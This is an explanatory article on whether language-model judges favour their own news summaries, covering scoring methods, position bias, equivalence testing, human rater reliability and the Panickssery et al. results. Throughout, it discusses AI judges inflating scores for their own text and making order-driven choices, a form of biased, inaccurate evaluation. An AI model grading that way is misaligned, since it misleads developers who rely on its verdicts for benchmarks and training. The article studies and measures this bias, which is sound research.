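# Do language models favour their own summaries when people see no difference in quality?

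## What is measured when a model judges its own summary?

A *judge model* is a language model that scores a text or chooses the better of two, sometimes including text it generated itself. *Self-preference* is its tendency to favour its own text, whatever the reason. Much of the evidence on self-preference comes from summaries of news articles, where developers already use models to grade model-written text.

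*Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) prints a sample BBC article about a light aircraft that made an emergency landing on Sao Joao beach, near Lisbon, and killed a man and a young girl. Suppose that two models each summarise the article in one sentence (both sentences are invented). The first writes, "Two sunbathers died when a light aircraft came down on a beach near Lisbon." The second writes, "A small plane making an emergency landing on a Portuguese beach killed a man and a girl." An experimenter gives the second model the article and both sentences, without names, and asks which it prefers, and it picks its own. Most readers would struggle to say which is better, and this one pick doesn't show whether the model favoured its own text, noticed some small merit in it, or chose more or less at random.

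### Why models grade summaries at all

An article has many good summaries. In translation, as Narayan and colleagues point out, the source sentence often fixes the meaning of the target sentence almost word for word, but a summariser has to decide which few facts to keep and how to word them. There is no single correct summary to check against, so somebody has to read the summaries and judge them.

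Human judgments are the obvious choice, but they are expensive to collect. SummEval, a widely used collection of human ratings, covers 16 summarising systems on 100 articles each. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, resampled those ratings, and those of a similar collection, to see how much the ranking of the systems would change with different articles. The ranking still changed noticeably with 100 articles, and they thought the cost of collecting enough judgments for a stable ranking might be prohibitive.

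For years, the cheap alternative was ROUGE, a family of scores that count the words or word sequences a summary shares with a *reference summary*, the human-written one that comes with the dataset. ROUGE can score a false summary above a true one. The BBC's own summary of the beach accident begins "A man and a child have been killed". "Two sunbathers died" is true but shares no words with it and scores zero. The false statement "A man and a child have been rescued" shares seven of the eight words and scores 0.875 on single words.

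Over a whole test set such accidents partly average out, and ROUGE can separate a poor system from a good one, but it is much less reliable when two systems score close together. Deutsch and colleagues surveyed recent papers and found that the typical claimed improvement on one standard dataset was about half a ROUGE point (on a scale of 100). For systems that close, their best estimate of the correlation between ROUGE and human ranking was near zero. *Neural Text Summarization* (2019) had already reported weak correlations with human ratings for some kinds of system.

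A judge model reads the article and the candidate summary, much as a person would, and needs no reference summary. It can judge thousands of summaries in an afternoon. Developers use its verdicts to rank models on benchmarks, to train models, and to let a model revise its own drafts. A model revising its own drafts is both writer and grader by design, and the same model often fills both roles in the other uses too. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), the best-known study of the question, examines this overlap.

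### Two collections of news

Panickssery and colleagues drew 1,000 articles from each of two datasets, and most later work on summaries uses one or both.

Narayan and colleagues' XSUM dataset contains 226,711 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017. The reference summary is each article's introductory sentence, usually written by the same journalist as the rest. Articles average 431 words and summaries 23.

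CNN/DailyMail began as a set of reading tests. Both news sites put a few bullet points beside their stories. In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) collected some 300,000 stories with their bullets and made fill-in-the-blank questions by blanking out one name at a time. Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond*, joined each story's bullets in their original order and treated the result as a summary. These reference summaries average 53 words, in three or four short sentences.

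The two also differ in how much their reference summaries reuse the article's wording. In XSUM, about 83 percent of the two-word sequences in a reference summary never occur in the article, compared with about 54 percent in the CNN and Daily Mail material, so XSUM leaves a model more room for its own phrasing. Journalists wrote both sets of references to appear beside or above the story on a web page, not for use in a test.

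To keep the machine summaries similar in length and format, Panickssery and colleagues asked each model for one sentence of at most 30 words for XSUM articles, and three or four lines of under 20 words each for CNN/DailyMail articles. They then removed bullet marks, numbering and openers such as "Here are some highlights", and matched capitals and punctuation to the human summaries. Otherwise, formatting alone could have revealed the source of a summary.

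### Two ways of asking

In *paired scoring*, the judge model sees the article and two summaries and answers "1" or "2". Panickssery and colleagues describe this as choosing the higher-quality summary, but in the prompt they ask the model which summary it prefers. In *single scoring*, the model sees the article and one summary and returns a number from 1 to 5. They do not tell the model what a 3 or a 5 means.

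A bare "1" or "2" throws information away. Before it emits anything, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the experimenter can read off the two that matter. Dividing by their sum gives a confidence between 0 and 1 that the model picks its own text:

$$p = \frac{P(\text{token for own summary})}{P(\text{token for own summary}) + P(\text{token for the other})}$$

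Single scoring also uses the model's probabilities. The model assigns a probability to each of the five grades, and the final rating is the average of the grades weighted by those probabilities. For example, a model that puts 0.1 on grade 3, 0.6 on grade 4 and 0.3 on grade 5 gives a rating of 4.2. To compare two summaries, Panickssery and colleagues divide the rating of the model's own summary by the sum of both ratings. If the other summary is rated 3.9, the result is 4.2 / 8.1, or about 0.52.

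That last step puts both methods on a scale where 0.5 means no preference, but single scoring gives a narrower range of results. A summary scored 5 against a rival's 4 gets 5/9, or 0.56, and even a 5 against a 1 gets only 0.83, while a paired score can reach 1. A single-scoring result of 0.55 may therefore reflect a difference of about a full grade, and a reader who compares it directly with a paired score of 0.55 will underestimate it.

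### Position bias

In paired scoring, judge models also tend to choose a summary based on the order in which the two appear, which is called *position bias*. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the order, GPT-4 changed which summary it preferred in 25 percent of cases. GPT-3.5 did so in 58 percent and Llama 2 in 89 percent, so Llama 2's choice hardly depended on the summaries themselves.

Newer judge models differ widely in position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of chatbot answers and measured how far the share of wins for one position was from one half. Claude Opus 4.6 was off by 0.004, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.038, GPT-5.4 by 0.083 and the small Qwen 3 8B by 0.192. Repeating a question in the same order does not reveal this bias, since two of the judges gave nearly the same verdicts across repeated runs and were still badly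 skewed by position. Those figures are for chat, but *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) also detected systematic order effects on pairs of summaries from SummEval. The pairs that matter for self-preference are those close in quality, and position bias is strongest on such pairs, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026).

The usual remedy is to ask twice, with the order swapped, and average. Here is the beach pair with invented probabilities:

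| Order shown | Probability of "1" | Probability of "2" | Confidence in own summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own summary first | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90 |
| Own summary second | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.24 / 0.80 = 0.30 |
| Average | | | 0.60 |

The likelier answer is "1" in both orders, so the model's two verdicts contradict each other. The probabilities still show a lean towards its own summary, which got 0.90 when it was listed first, while the rival got only 0.70 in that position. The model's own summary therefore got 0.30 when it was listed second, and the score for this pair is the average of 0.90 and 0.30, which is 0.60.

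Zhang and colleagues show why testing only one order cannot separate a model's preference between two texts from the effect of their position. In their model, confidence is expressed as log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. The log-odds are $2\theta + 2\beta$ in one order and $2\theta - 2\beta$ in the other, where $\theta$ is the preference between the texts and $\beta$ is the effect of position. One order gives one equation with two unknowns. With both orders, adding the equations isolates $\theta$ and subtracting them isolates $\beta$.

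Panickssery and colleagues average the probabilities, which is a rougher version of the log-odds method. With averaging, position alone cannot move the score from 0.5, but real preferences are also pulled toward the middle. The beach pair scores 0.60 this way and would score 0.66 with the log-odds method. A model that answers "1" with near certainty whatever the summaries scores 0.5, the same as a model that compares them and rates them equally. A score near 0.5 from a judge with Llama 2's reversal rate is therefore no evidence of fairness. As a check, Panickssery and colleagues also counted plain verdicts, setting aside as ambiguous every pair for which the verdict changed with the order of the summaries.

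Scoring each summary on its own avoids bias from which summary comes first. The order in which the prompt lists the possible scores may still bias the result, and *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests for this by rotating that order.

### From a score to a claim of bias

Average the pair scores over a whole dataset of $N$ articles and the result is the *self-preference score*:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p_i^{\text{own first}} + p_i^{\text{own second}}}{2}$$

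A model may score 0.70 against a rival because it writes better summaries, rather than because it is biased. A fair judge ought to choose the better summaries more often than not. Panickssery and colleagues likewise say that self-preference is justified if the model's own text is of higher quality.

Something outside the model has to say how good the summaries are, and for summaries that means people. Let $H$ be the *human win rate*, the share of human judgments that prefer the judge model's summaries to the same rival's. The *excess preference* is then

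$$E = S - H$$

If $S$ is 0.70, the excess is zero when the human win rate $H$ is 0.70, 0.20 when $H$ is 0.50, and 0.40 when $H$ is 0.30. The model's behaviour is the same in all three cases. The argument for bias therefore depends on $H$, and an error in the human ratings directly affects the conclusion.

Having two models judge the same pairs of summaries, one written by each model, is a partial test of self-preference that needs no human ratings. If both judge fairly, their self-preference scores should add up to about 1, because choosing one model's summary means rejecting the other's. A sum above 1 means that on some articles each model prefers its own summary, so either at least one model is wrong or the two summaries are equally good. The sum does not show which model is wrong, or by how much.

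The subtraction can also make a discerning judge look biased, because $S$ averages a model's probabilities while $H$ counts the votes of people, who are noisy. Suppose the judge's own summaries are slightly better in every pair, but the difference is so small that only six readers in ten choose them. A discerning model that ignored authorship would still pick those summaries every time. $S$ would be 1 and $H$ would be 0.6, and the excess of 0.4 would come entirely from the model's closer reading. This problem mostly disappears if $H$ is 0.5 because each side's summaries are better in about half the pairs. A discerning judge would then pick its own summaries about half the time, so $S$ should also be near 0.5. The model might still detect a merit that no reader notices, but it is unclear in what sense that would be a merit.

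It helps to take the pairs apart by quality. Where the model's own summary is better, choosing it is correct, and Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, call this legitimate self-preference. Where its own summary is worse, choosing it is a mistake, and they call that harmful. (Whether the mistake has anything to do with authorship is a further question, since judges also make mistakes about other models' texts.)

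*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) puts the two into one formula, for the situation in which a trusted verdict exists on every pair and there are no ties. Let $w$ be the share of pairs in which the model's own text is better, $a$ the average probability that it picks its own text in those pairs, and $b$ the same probability in the pairs where its text is worse. Then $S = wa + (1-w)b$, and taking away $w$, the win rate that a perfect judge would report, leaves

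$$S - w = (1-w)\,b \;-\; w\,(1-a)$$

The first term is the share of pairs in which the model picks its own summary although it is not better, and the second is the share in which it rejects its own summary although it is better. The second is subtracted from the first, so the total can be small even when the model makes many wrong choices. Suppose the model's summary is better in 60 percent of pairs, and the model picks its own in 90 percent of those and in 30 percent of the rest. The first term is then 0.12 and the second is 0.06, which leaves a total of only 0.06.

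That formula does not cover pairs of equal quality, which are common with summaries. Neither choice is a mistake in such a pair, so the model in the beach example did nothing wrong by picking its own sentence. Across many such pairs, though, a fair judge should pick its own text about half the time, and better writing cannot explain a consistently higher rate. Panickssery and colleagues therefore define self-preference as a model rating its own output higher than others' while people consider the texts equally good. Their human test did not quite meet that condition. In the published version of the paper, people preferred one model's summaries to another's in 57 to 63 percent of comparisons.

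## How do researchers establish that people see no quality gap?

The excess preference $E = S - H$ is only as reliable as the human win rate $H$. The best source for $H$ is a new test in which people judge the same pairs of summaries as the model. The next best is ratings that other researchers collected earlier. Researchers without any human data can use other language models as judges instead of people, or they can compare the verdicts of the two models that wrote the summaries. Even the best of these methods can easily fail to show that two sets of summaries are equal in quality.

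### Showing people the same pairs

In a new human comparison, people do the same task as the judge model and choose between two summaries after reading them and the article. Panickssery and colleagues added a test of this kind, with 900 judgments, to the published version of their paper. Because people and the model judge the same texts, a difference between $S$ and $H$ can't come from a different choice of articles or writers.

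If readers cannot answer "no difference", those who see none still have to pick a summary. A win rate of 50 percent could then mean that all the readers were indifferent, or that they held strong and opposite opinions. A tie option separates these cases, but the researcher then has to decide how to count the ties. Suppose that 100 readers give 20 votes to A, 10 to B and 70 to neither. If the researcher drops the ties, A's win rate is 67 percent. If each tie counts as half a vote for each side, it is 55 percent. The 55 percent figure is the one to compare with a self-preference score, because that score also averages over every pair, including those on which the model's confidence is 0.5.

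A single overall vote can also hide differences that cancel out. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers, three per sample, rate summaries written by humans and by five recent models. They used a scale of 1 to 5 for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' on informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on coherence. If readers cared enough about coherence, their overall votes could have split evenly between human and model summaries even though they saw differences in both content and coherence.

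### Why "no significant difference" is not equality

Suppose readers prefer system A's summary to system B's in 54 of 100 comparisons. If readers had no preference at all, a gap at least that large would turn up almost half the time, so the researcher reports no significant difference. But the 95 percent confidence interval for A's win rate runs from about 44 to 64 percent, so the result is compatible with no preference and also with A winning nearly two-thirds of comparisons.

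*Statistical power* is the probability that a test detects a difference that really exists. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) describes a case where 65 percent of people prefer one system to another. With 100 people, more than 80 percent of experiments would find a significant difference. With 25 people, only about 30 percent would, and the rest would find no significant difference even though most people prefer one system.

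Tests with human raters are often small. Card and colleagues collected 117 comparisons, from 41 papers at a 2019 conference, in which people rated machine-written text on a scale. In 69 percent of the experiments people rated 100 items or fewer, and most commonly each item received three ratings. In simulations with the amount of disagreement found in most of their datasets, a test with three workers and 100 items could reliably detect only large differences, of about a fifth of the scale.

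Small human evaluations of summaries can also miss real differences. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) built RoSE, a collection of some 22,000 human judgments of summaries, and calculated how often tests of different sizes would separate two systems. When the systems were 1 to 2 points apart on a version of ROUGE, a test on 100 articles had about a 20% chance of detecting the difference, and a test on 500 articles had about a 50% chance. They found that recent papers typically used 50 to 100 articles. Researchers are most likely to describe two systems as equal when their scores are this close.

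Reporting practice has changed somewhat since then. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form on which researchers record how they ran a human evaluation, includes a question about power. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a paper on whether legal sentences keep their meaning, reports a power of 0.33 in answer to that question, for the comparison of its two best metrics. A test with that power misses a real difference of the assumed size about two times out of three.

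To show that two sets of summaries are equal in quality, researchers need an *equivalence test*, which presumes a meaningful gap until the data rule it out. The researcher first chooses a margin, say 5 percentage points, and treats any true win rate between 45 and 55 percent as equal. The researcher must then reject both the hypothesis that the true rate is 45 percent or lower and the hypothesis that it is 55 percent or higher, each at the 5 percent level. In practice, the researcher checks whether the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies between 45 and 55 percent. A small or noisy sample produces a wide interval that fails this check, so a researcher can't establish equality by collecting too little data.

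The number of judgments needed follows from a standard approximation. For a margin $\delta$, a 5 percent error rate and an 80 percent chance of passing when the true win rate is exactly one half,

$$n = \frac{(z_{0.95} + z_{0.90})^2 \times 0.25}{\delta^2} = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2 \times 0.25}{0.05^2} \approx 860$$

The 0.25 is the variance of a single vote when readers split evenly, and the $z$ values are cut-off points of the normal distribution. The second is $z_{0.90}$ because the 20 percent risk of failing is divided equally between the two ends of the range. The researcher needs about 860 independent judgments for each pair of systems, and the observed win rate has to fall between roughly 47.8 and 52.2 percent.

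If the true win rate is exactly 50 percent, an equivalence test with a 10-point margin needs about 215 judgments, and one with a 2-point margin needs about 5,350. If the true rate is 52 percent, a test with a 5-point margin needs about 1,700. Panickssery and colleagues collected 300 judgments for each pair of models. With that many, only an exact split of 150 to 150 would pass the 5-point test, and two equal systems would produce that split about one time in twenty.

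These figures are valid only if the judgments are independent. Three people who read the same pair react to the same merits and faults, so their votes provide less information than three votes on three different pairs. If the correlation between votes on the same pair is 0.2, the figure of 860 rises to about 1,200.

The margin also limits what researchers can conclude from a self-preference score. Suppose an equivalence test has placed $H$ between 0.45 and 0.55. A judge model with $S = 0.70$ then has an excess of at least 0.15 that quality can't explain, but one with $S = 0.54$ may have no excess. A researcher who expects a small bias therefore needs a small margin, and halving the margin takes four times as many judgments.

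Many claims of parity are weaker than this. For instance, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues describe the outcome of an earlier comparison between models and freelance writers as "broadly comparable". This phrase could mean researchers have ruled out any gap above some size, or only that they looked for a gap and didn't find one.

### When readers make mistakes

An equivalence test has its own weakness, which is that careless readers make it easier to pass. Suppose that model A's summary really is better on 90 percent of pairs, but the readers are tired or have skimmed the articles, and they identify the better summary only 60 percent of the time. A then gets a vote when its summary is better and the reader is right, or when its summary is worse and the reader is wrong:

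$$H = 0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.58$$

When readers often misjudge which summary is better, a large advantage can look slight. If A judged these pairs without mistakes, its excess would be 0.32. If readers are right only 52 percent of the time, the human win rate falls to 51.6 percent, and with 860 judgments, researchers using the test would conclude more often than not that the two models are equal.

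The win rate alone doesn't reveal this, but the agreement between readers does. Two readers of the same pair agree if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 60 percent of the time, this happens in $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$ of cases, compared with 50 percent if they chose by tossing coins. If A's summary were instead better on 58 percent of pairs and readers never made a mistake, the human win rate would also be 58 percent, but the readers would always agree.

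A researcher could in principle infer 60 percent accuracy from 52 percent agreement, and then recover the true 90 percent, but the result would be too unstable to use. If the measured agreement happened to be 54 percent, the same calculation would give 78 percent. The calculation also assumes that readers make their mistakes independently and that all pairs are equally hard.

Even careful readers will split evenly, and so agree only about half the time, when two summaries are equally good. Researchers can distinguish this from poor reading by including some pairs in which one summary has an obvious flaw, such as reversing a fact in the article. If readers agree on the flawed pairs but split on the others, they probably saw little difference in quality in the others. If they split on all the pairs, their low agreement is very weak evidence that the summaries are equally good.

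Most researchers report agreement as *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 when readers agree fully and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts. The readers in the example disagree in 48 percent of cases, and chance would produce 48.7 percent, so their alpha is about 0.015.

People agree much more about whether a summary contains a specific fact than about how good its coverage is overall. When Liu, Fabbri and colleagues had crowd workers rate from 1 to 5 how well a summary covered an article's important points, agreement (alpha) was 0.22. When workers from the same pool decided whether one given fact appeared in the summary, it was about 0.75. The question a judge model gets in a self-preference test is closer to the broad rating.

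Recent studies differ widely in how they handle agreement between raters. *CADS* (2024), a review of research on summarising dialogue, found that researchers often don't report it. In *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025), which deals with product reviews, alpha was 0.70 after a first round of ratings and 0.86 after a second. For relevance, the paper credits the improvement to fuller guidelines on what counted as important. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues monitored agreement and report an alpha of at least 0.7. A high alpha suggests that raters weren't careless, but it doesn't make their ratings correct, as Liu, Fabbri and colleagues point out. Guidelines can teach all the raters a standard that other readers might not share.

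### Equal on average or equal on every article

A human win rate of 50 percent over a set of pairs could mean that people are equally likely to choose either summary in every pair, or that A's summary is clearly better on half the articles and clearly worse on the other half. A fair judge model should score about 0.5 over the whole set in both cases, so a score of 0.70 is suspicious even if the summaries are equal only on average.

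A claim that a model picked its own summary "where people saw no difference" should specify whether people saw no difference within each pair of summaries or only on average. If one model's summaries are clearly better on half the articles and clearly worse on the rest, people may have seen a difference in every pair even if the two models tie on average. In that case, a model that chose its own summary too often was wrong on specific articles that a researcher could identify.

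It is very hard to show that readers see no difference in quality between two summaries of a single article. A researcher would need 860 people to read the same pair to show that they split evenly to within 5 points, and more than 50 to show it to within 20 points. Most studies have three readers per pair, and with three votes and no tie option an even split is impossible. Three readers will be unanimous one time in four even if readers overall are evenly divided, and they will disagree almost half the time even if 80 percent of readers prefer the same summary. A researcher who labels pairs with split votes as equal will therefore include many that are not.

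Measures of reliability also apply either to individual summaries or to whole systems. *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2021) uses Krippendorff's alpha for judgments of individual summaries. For the ranking of whole systems it uses split-half reliability, which involves dividing the annotations into two independent groups and correlating the results. Mistakes about individual summaries partly cancel out over hundreds of summaries per system, so a set of annotations can rank systems consistently even when the judgments of single summaries are little better than guesses. Such annotations can support a claim that two models perform equally well on average, but they can't show which articles the two models summarised equally well.

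### Reusing ratings from other studies

Researchers can avoid paying for new human judgments by reusing existing collections. Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023), in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, used two large ones, SummEval and RoSE, to check whether automatic scores based on a language model were too high for that model's own summaries. They took expert ratings of summaries by BART, T5 and GPT-2, three older language models, from SummEval, and human scores for BART and GPT-3 from RoSE. They then measured how closely the automatic scores tracked the human ones.

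In SummEval, the experts' ratings across four qualities averaged 4.57 out of 5 for BART's summaries and 4.52 for T5's. A reused collection is unlikely to come much closer to parity. But the median was 4.67 for both models, which left the experts little room to record that one summary was better than another. GPT-2's summaries averaged 3.57, so a judge model's preference for BART's summaries over GPT-2's would match the experts' ratings.

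The ratings in the SummEval collection also depend heavily on who gave them. *SummEval* (2020), the paper that introduced the collection, reports that the experts differed considerably in a first round and that a second round raised their agreement to 0.71. Relevance and coherence remained the most disputed qualities. *Rating Roulette* (2025) re-analysed the data and found that the experts' alpha was 0.80 for consistency with the article, 0.59 for fluency and 0.40 for relevance, while the crowd workers' alphas were between 0.48 and 0.51. Agreement between experts and crowd workers never exceeded 0.25. *SummEval* also found that errors in a summary lowered the experts' scores for coherence, consistency and relevance but had no matching effect on the crowd workers' scores. Crowd workers could therefore rate two sets of summaries as equal when experts would not.

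RoSE avoids part of this problem because its annotators have a narrower task. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues split each reference summary into short facts, and crowd workers marked which of them appeared in a machine summary. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of facts and $\mathcal{A}_s$ the subset found in summary $s$, the score is

$$f(s) = \frac{|\mathcal{A}_s|}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

Suppose the reference for the beach accident contains four facts: a man died, a child died, a plane made an emergency landing, and it happened on a beach. "A small plane making an emergency landing on a Portuguese beach killed a man and a girl" contains all four and scores 1. "Two sunbathers died when a light aircraft came down on a beach near Lisbon" scores 0.25 because it contains only the beach, and Lisbon isn't on the list. Most readers would find the two sentences about equally good, so an equal score in RoSE means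 something quite different from readers judging two summaries equally good.

Length also affects the score, since a longer summary has room for more facts. The researchers therefore also report a version of the score that penalizes summaries longer than the reference. The system GSum wrote 78 words on average and covered 44.5 percent of the facts, while GLOBAL wrote 56 words and covered 36.4 percent. With the penalty, they scored 34.9 and 34.1. Whether the two systems are equal depends on whether the 22 extra words make a summary worse for the reader.

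People can even reverse the order of two systems when the question changes. On a subset of 100 articles, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues compared the share of reference facts with ratings from 1 to 5 for coverage of the article:

| System | Share of reference facts | Rating with the article | Rating without the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.367 | 3.52 | 3.58 |
| GPT-3 | 0.268 | 3.76 | 3.72 |

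BART's summaries contained more of the reference facts, but readers rated GPT-3's higher. They also rated GPT-3's higher when they had not seen the article and so could not have known what a summary left out. Across twelve systems, including BART but not GPT-3, ratings given with the article had a correlation of 0.93 with ratings given without it, and of 0.88 with summary length.

Among four annotators who had each rated about 20 examples, an annotator's ratings with the article correlated more strongly with the same annotator's ratings without it (0.40) than with other people's ratings with it (0.19). So when people say that two summaries are equally good, they may largely mean that they like the style and length of both. If so, a judge model that had checked the facts could disagree with them for good reasons, while one that also favoured long, smooth text would look fair.

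A more basic limitation is that these collections are old. A human win rate is only useful for testing self-preference if the collection contains the judge's own summaries. SummEval dates from 2020 and RoSE from 2022, so neither contains summaries by current judge models.

### Letting other models stand in for people

A *third-party judge* is a model that wrote neither summary. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this idea to measure bias. Their DBG score is the difference between the biased judge's scores and those of a "gold" judge. They tested it on chatbot answers, translations and factual questions, but the method is not specific to these tasks.

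They start from a common model of choice, in which the probability of preferring one text depends on the difference in quality. Let $\delta$ be the quality of the judge model's own text minus that of its rival (here it is no longer the margin of a test), and let $b$ be the bonus that the judge model gives its own text. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability. A fair judge picks the model's own text with probability $\sigma(\delta)$ and the biased judge with probability $\sigma(\delta + b)$. Averaged over all items,

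$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\right]$$

This is the excess preference with a gold judge in place of people. The formula also shows why equal pairs are useful for detecting bias. With a bonus of 0.5 and two equally good texts, the judge model picks its own in 62 percent of cases, 12 points more than a fair judge. If its own text is much better, with $\delta = 3$, a fair judge already picks that text in 95 percent of cases, and the same bonus adds less than 2 points. Two excess scores are therefore hard to compare if they come from pairs with different quality gaps.

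Chen, Wang and colleagues built their gold judge by combining the verdicts of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They tested judge models from other families, so that no gold judge would be related to the models that wrote the texts. Comparing a model's verdicts with the gold judge's sometimes changed the conclusion. On chatbot instructions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3 percent against those of Llama 3.1 70B, which looks like a slight self-preference. The gold judge gave Qwen's answers 54.5 percent, so by that standard Qwen had slightly underrated them.

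The method works only if the gold judges don't share a bias. Averaging three models' scores removes errors in different directions, but if all three give higher scores to long answers or a certain polished tone, the average has the same bias. The DBG score then leaves out whatever part of that bias the tested model shares, even though people might not have it.

Chen, Wang and colleagues checked their gold judge against people on 100 instructions, each answered by a large and a small Llama model. People preferred the large model's answer 63 percent of the time, and the gold judge preferred it 66 percent of the time. They agreed on 74 percent of individual items, compared with about 54 percent expected by chance given those win rates. The win rates were similar despite the disagreements because most of these cancelled out. With only 100 items, the confidence interval for the human figure runs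 from about 53 to 72 percent, so the check couldn't have detected a bias of several percentage points in the gold judge. The two models also differed greatly in size, and a stand-in for human judges is most likely to err on closely matched pairs.

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues provide some comparable evidence for summaries. They also had their five models judge the summaries, leaving out each model's judgments of its own summaries. Human-written summaries beat the models' in 66 to 90 percent of comparisons when crowd workers judged, and in 70 to 95 percent when the other models did, depending on the model and dataset. The researchers suggest that the models applied the criteria more uniformly than individual readers. That would fit, since readers' mistakes pull a win rate towards 50 percent, but a preference shared by the judge models could also produce more lopsided results.

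Ties are also a problem here. When *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* repeated the experiments of Chen, Wang and colleagues, using GPT-5 as the stand-in for summaries, it required two of the three gold judges to agree and excluded ties. That makes sense for a study of clear mistakes, but it removes any pairs in which the gold judges could not pick a better summary. A study of what a judge model does when neither summary is better would need those pairs.

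### Comparing two judges without human data

The last method uses no outside judgment of quality. In the first version of their paper, which had no human comparison, Panickssery and colleagues argued that the models must favour their own summaries because any two models' self-preference scores added up to more than 1. They still use this argument in the published version, as "indirect evidence".

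A little algebra makes the argument exact. For two models A and B, let $t$ be the true share of pairs in which A's summary is better, with no ties, so that B's true share is $1 - t$. The two excesses are then

$$E_A = S_A - t, \qquad E_B = S_B - (1 - t)$$

Adding the two removes the unknown $t$:

$$E_A + E_B = S_A + S_B - 1$$

Say that A picks its own summaries with an average probability of 0.80 and B picks its own with 0.45. The total bias is $0.80 + 0.45 - 1 = 0.25$, and nobody had to read a summary to find that out. How this bias divides between the two models depends on $t$:

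| True share of pairs won by A | Excess of A | Excess of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.675 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.55 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.05 |

Model B's score is below 0.5, so it doesn't appear to favour its own summaries. But if model A's summaries are really better in 80 percent of the pairs, B is biased towards its own summaries and A is unbiased. If the two models are equally good, A favours its own summaries, and its bias is larger than the net bias of the two models because B slightly underrates itself.

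A gold judge makes it possible to work out how much each model favours itself. Qwen gave itself 52.3 percent and Llama gave itself 50.0 percent, which together exceed 100 percent by 2.3 points. If the gold judge's 54.5 percent is taken as Qwen's true share, Llama's is 45.5 percent, so Qwen underrated itself by 2.2 points and Llama overrated itself by 4.5.

A sum above 1 can also come from a difference in taste. Suppose model A writes short summaries and prefers short ones, while model B writes detailed summaries and prefers detailed ones. Each will favour its own summaries, but would favour another writer's summaries in the same style just as much. People differ in the same way, so neither model is obviously making a mistake. The sum is the same whether the models respond to authorship or to length.

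Poor judgment can also raise the sum. Suppose A writes the better summary in 80 percent of pairs and judges perfectly, so $S_A = 0.80$. B always answers "1", so averaging over both orders gives $S_B = 0.50$. The sum is 1.30, although neither model favours its own summaries. B's score exceeds its true share of 0.20 only because its answers don't depend on quality. This is a realistic concern for a judge like Llama 2, whose verdicts mostly followed the order of the summaries.

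If each model picked one summary per pair, a sum above 1 would guarantee that both models chose their own summary on some articles. Averaged probabilities don't guarantee this, because the sum also exceeds 1 when one model gives its own summary 0.80 and the other gives 0.50, which indicates no preference. This problem disappears when the summaries are equally good on average, since a perfect judge and one that always answers "1" should then both score 0.5. Researchers need human judgments to know that the summaries are equally good.

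## Do models favour their own summaries over those of other models?

The claim that language models favour their own summaries rests largely on one experiment, which Panickssery and colleagues ran on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the smallest Llama 2 model (7 billion parameters). All three date from 2023 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them several times. When the models compared summaries in pairs, GPT-4 strongly favoured its own. GPT-3.5 mildly favoured its own on one dataset and mildly disfavoured them on the other, while Llama 2's choices depended almost entirely on the order in which the summaries were presented.

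### How the experiment worked

Each model summarised the same 2,000 articles from XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. The researchers set the temperature to zero, so each model wrote its most likely wording instead of choosing at random among likely ones. Every article had one summary from each model and a human-written one from the dataset.

The same models then judged the summaries, both in pairs and one at a time. The prompts did not name the author of any summary, and the models had no record of having written any of them. For the one-at-a-time scoring, the researchers added summaries by Claude 2, which never acted as a judge.

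Panickssery and colleagues object that the models in the earlier study by Liu, Moosavi and Lin differed too much in ability, which made it hard to control for quality. They consider their own three models closer in ability, but people still preferred GPT-4's summaries to Llama 2's in 63 percent of comparisons.

### The paired scores

These are the self-preference scores from paired scoring, averaged over all opponents:

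| Judge model | XSUM | CNN/DailyMail | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.705 | 0.912 | 0.81 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.582 | 0.431 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 | 0.511 | 0.505 | 0.51 |

Panickssery and colleagues report as their first finding that all three models disproportionately favour their own summaries, but the paired scores support this only for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 scores below 0.5 on CNN/DailyMail, so it preferred other sources' summaries to its own there, and its mean over both datasets is almost exactly neutral.

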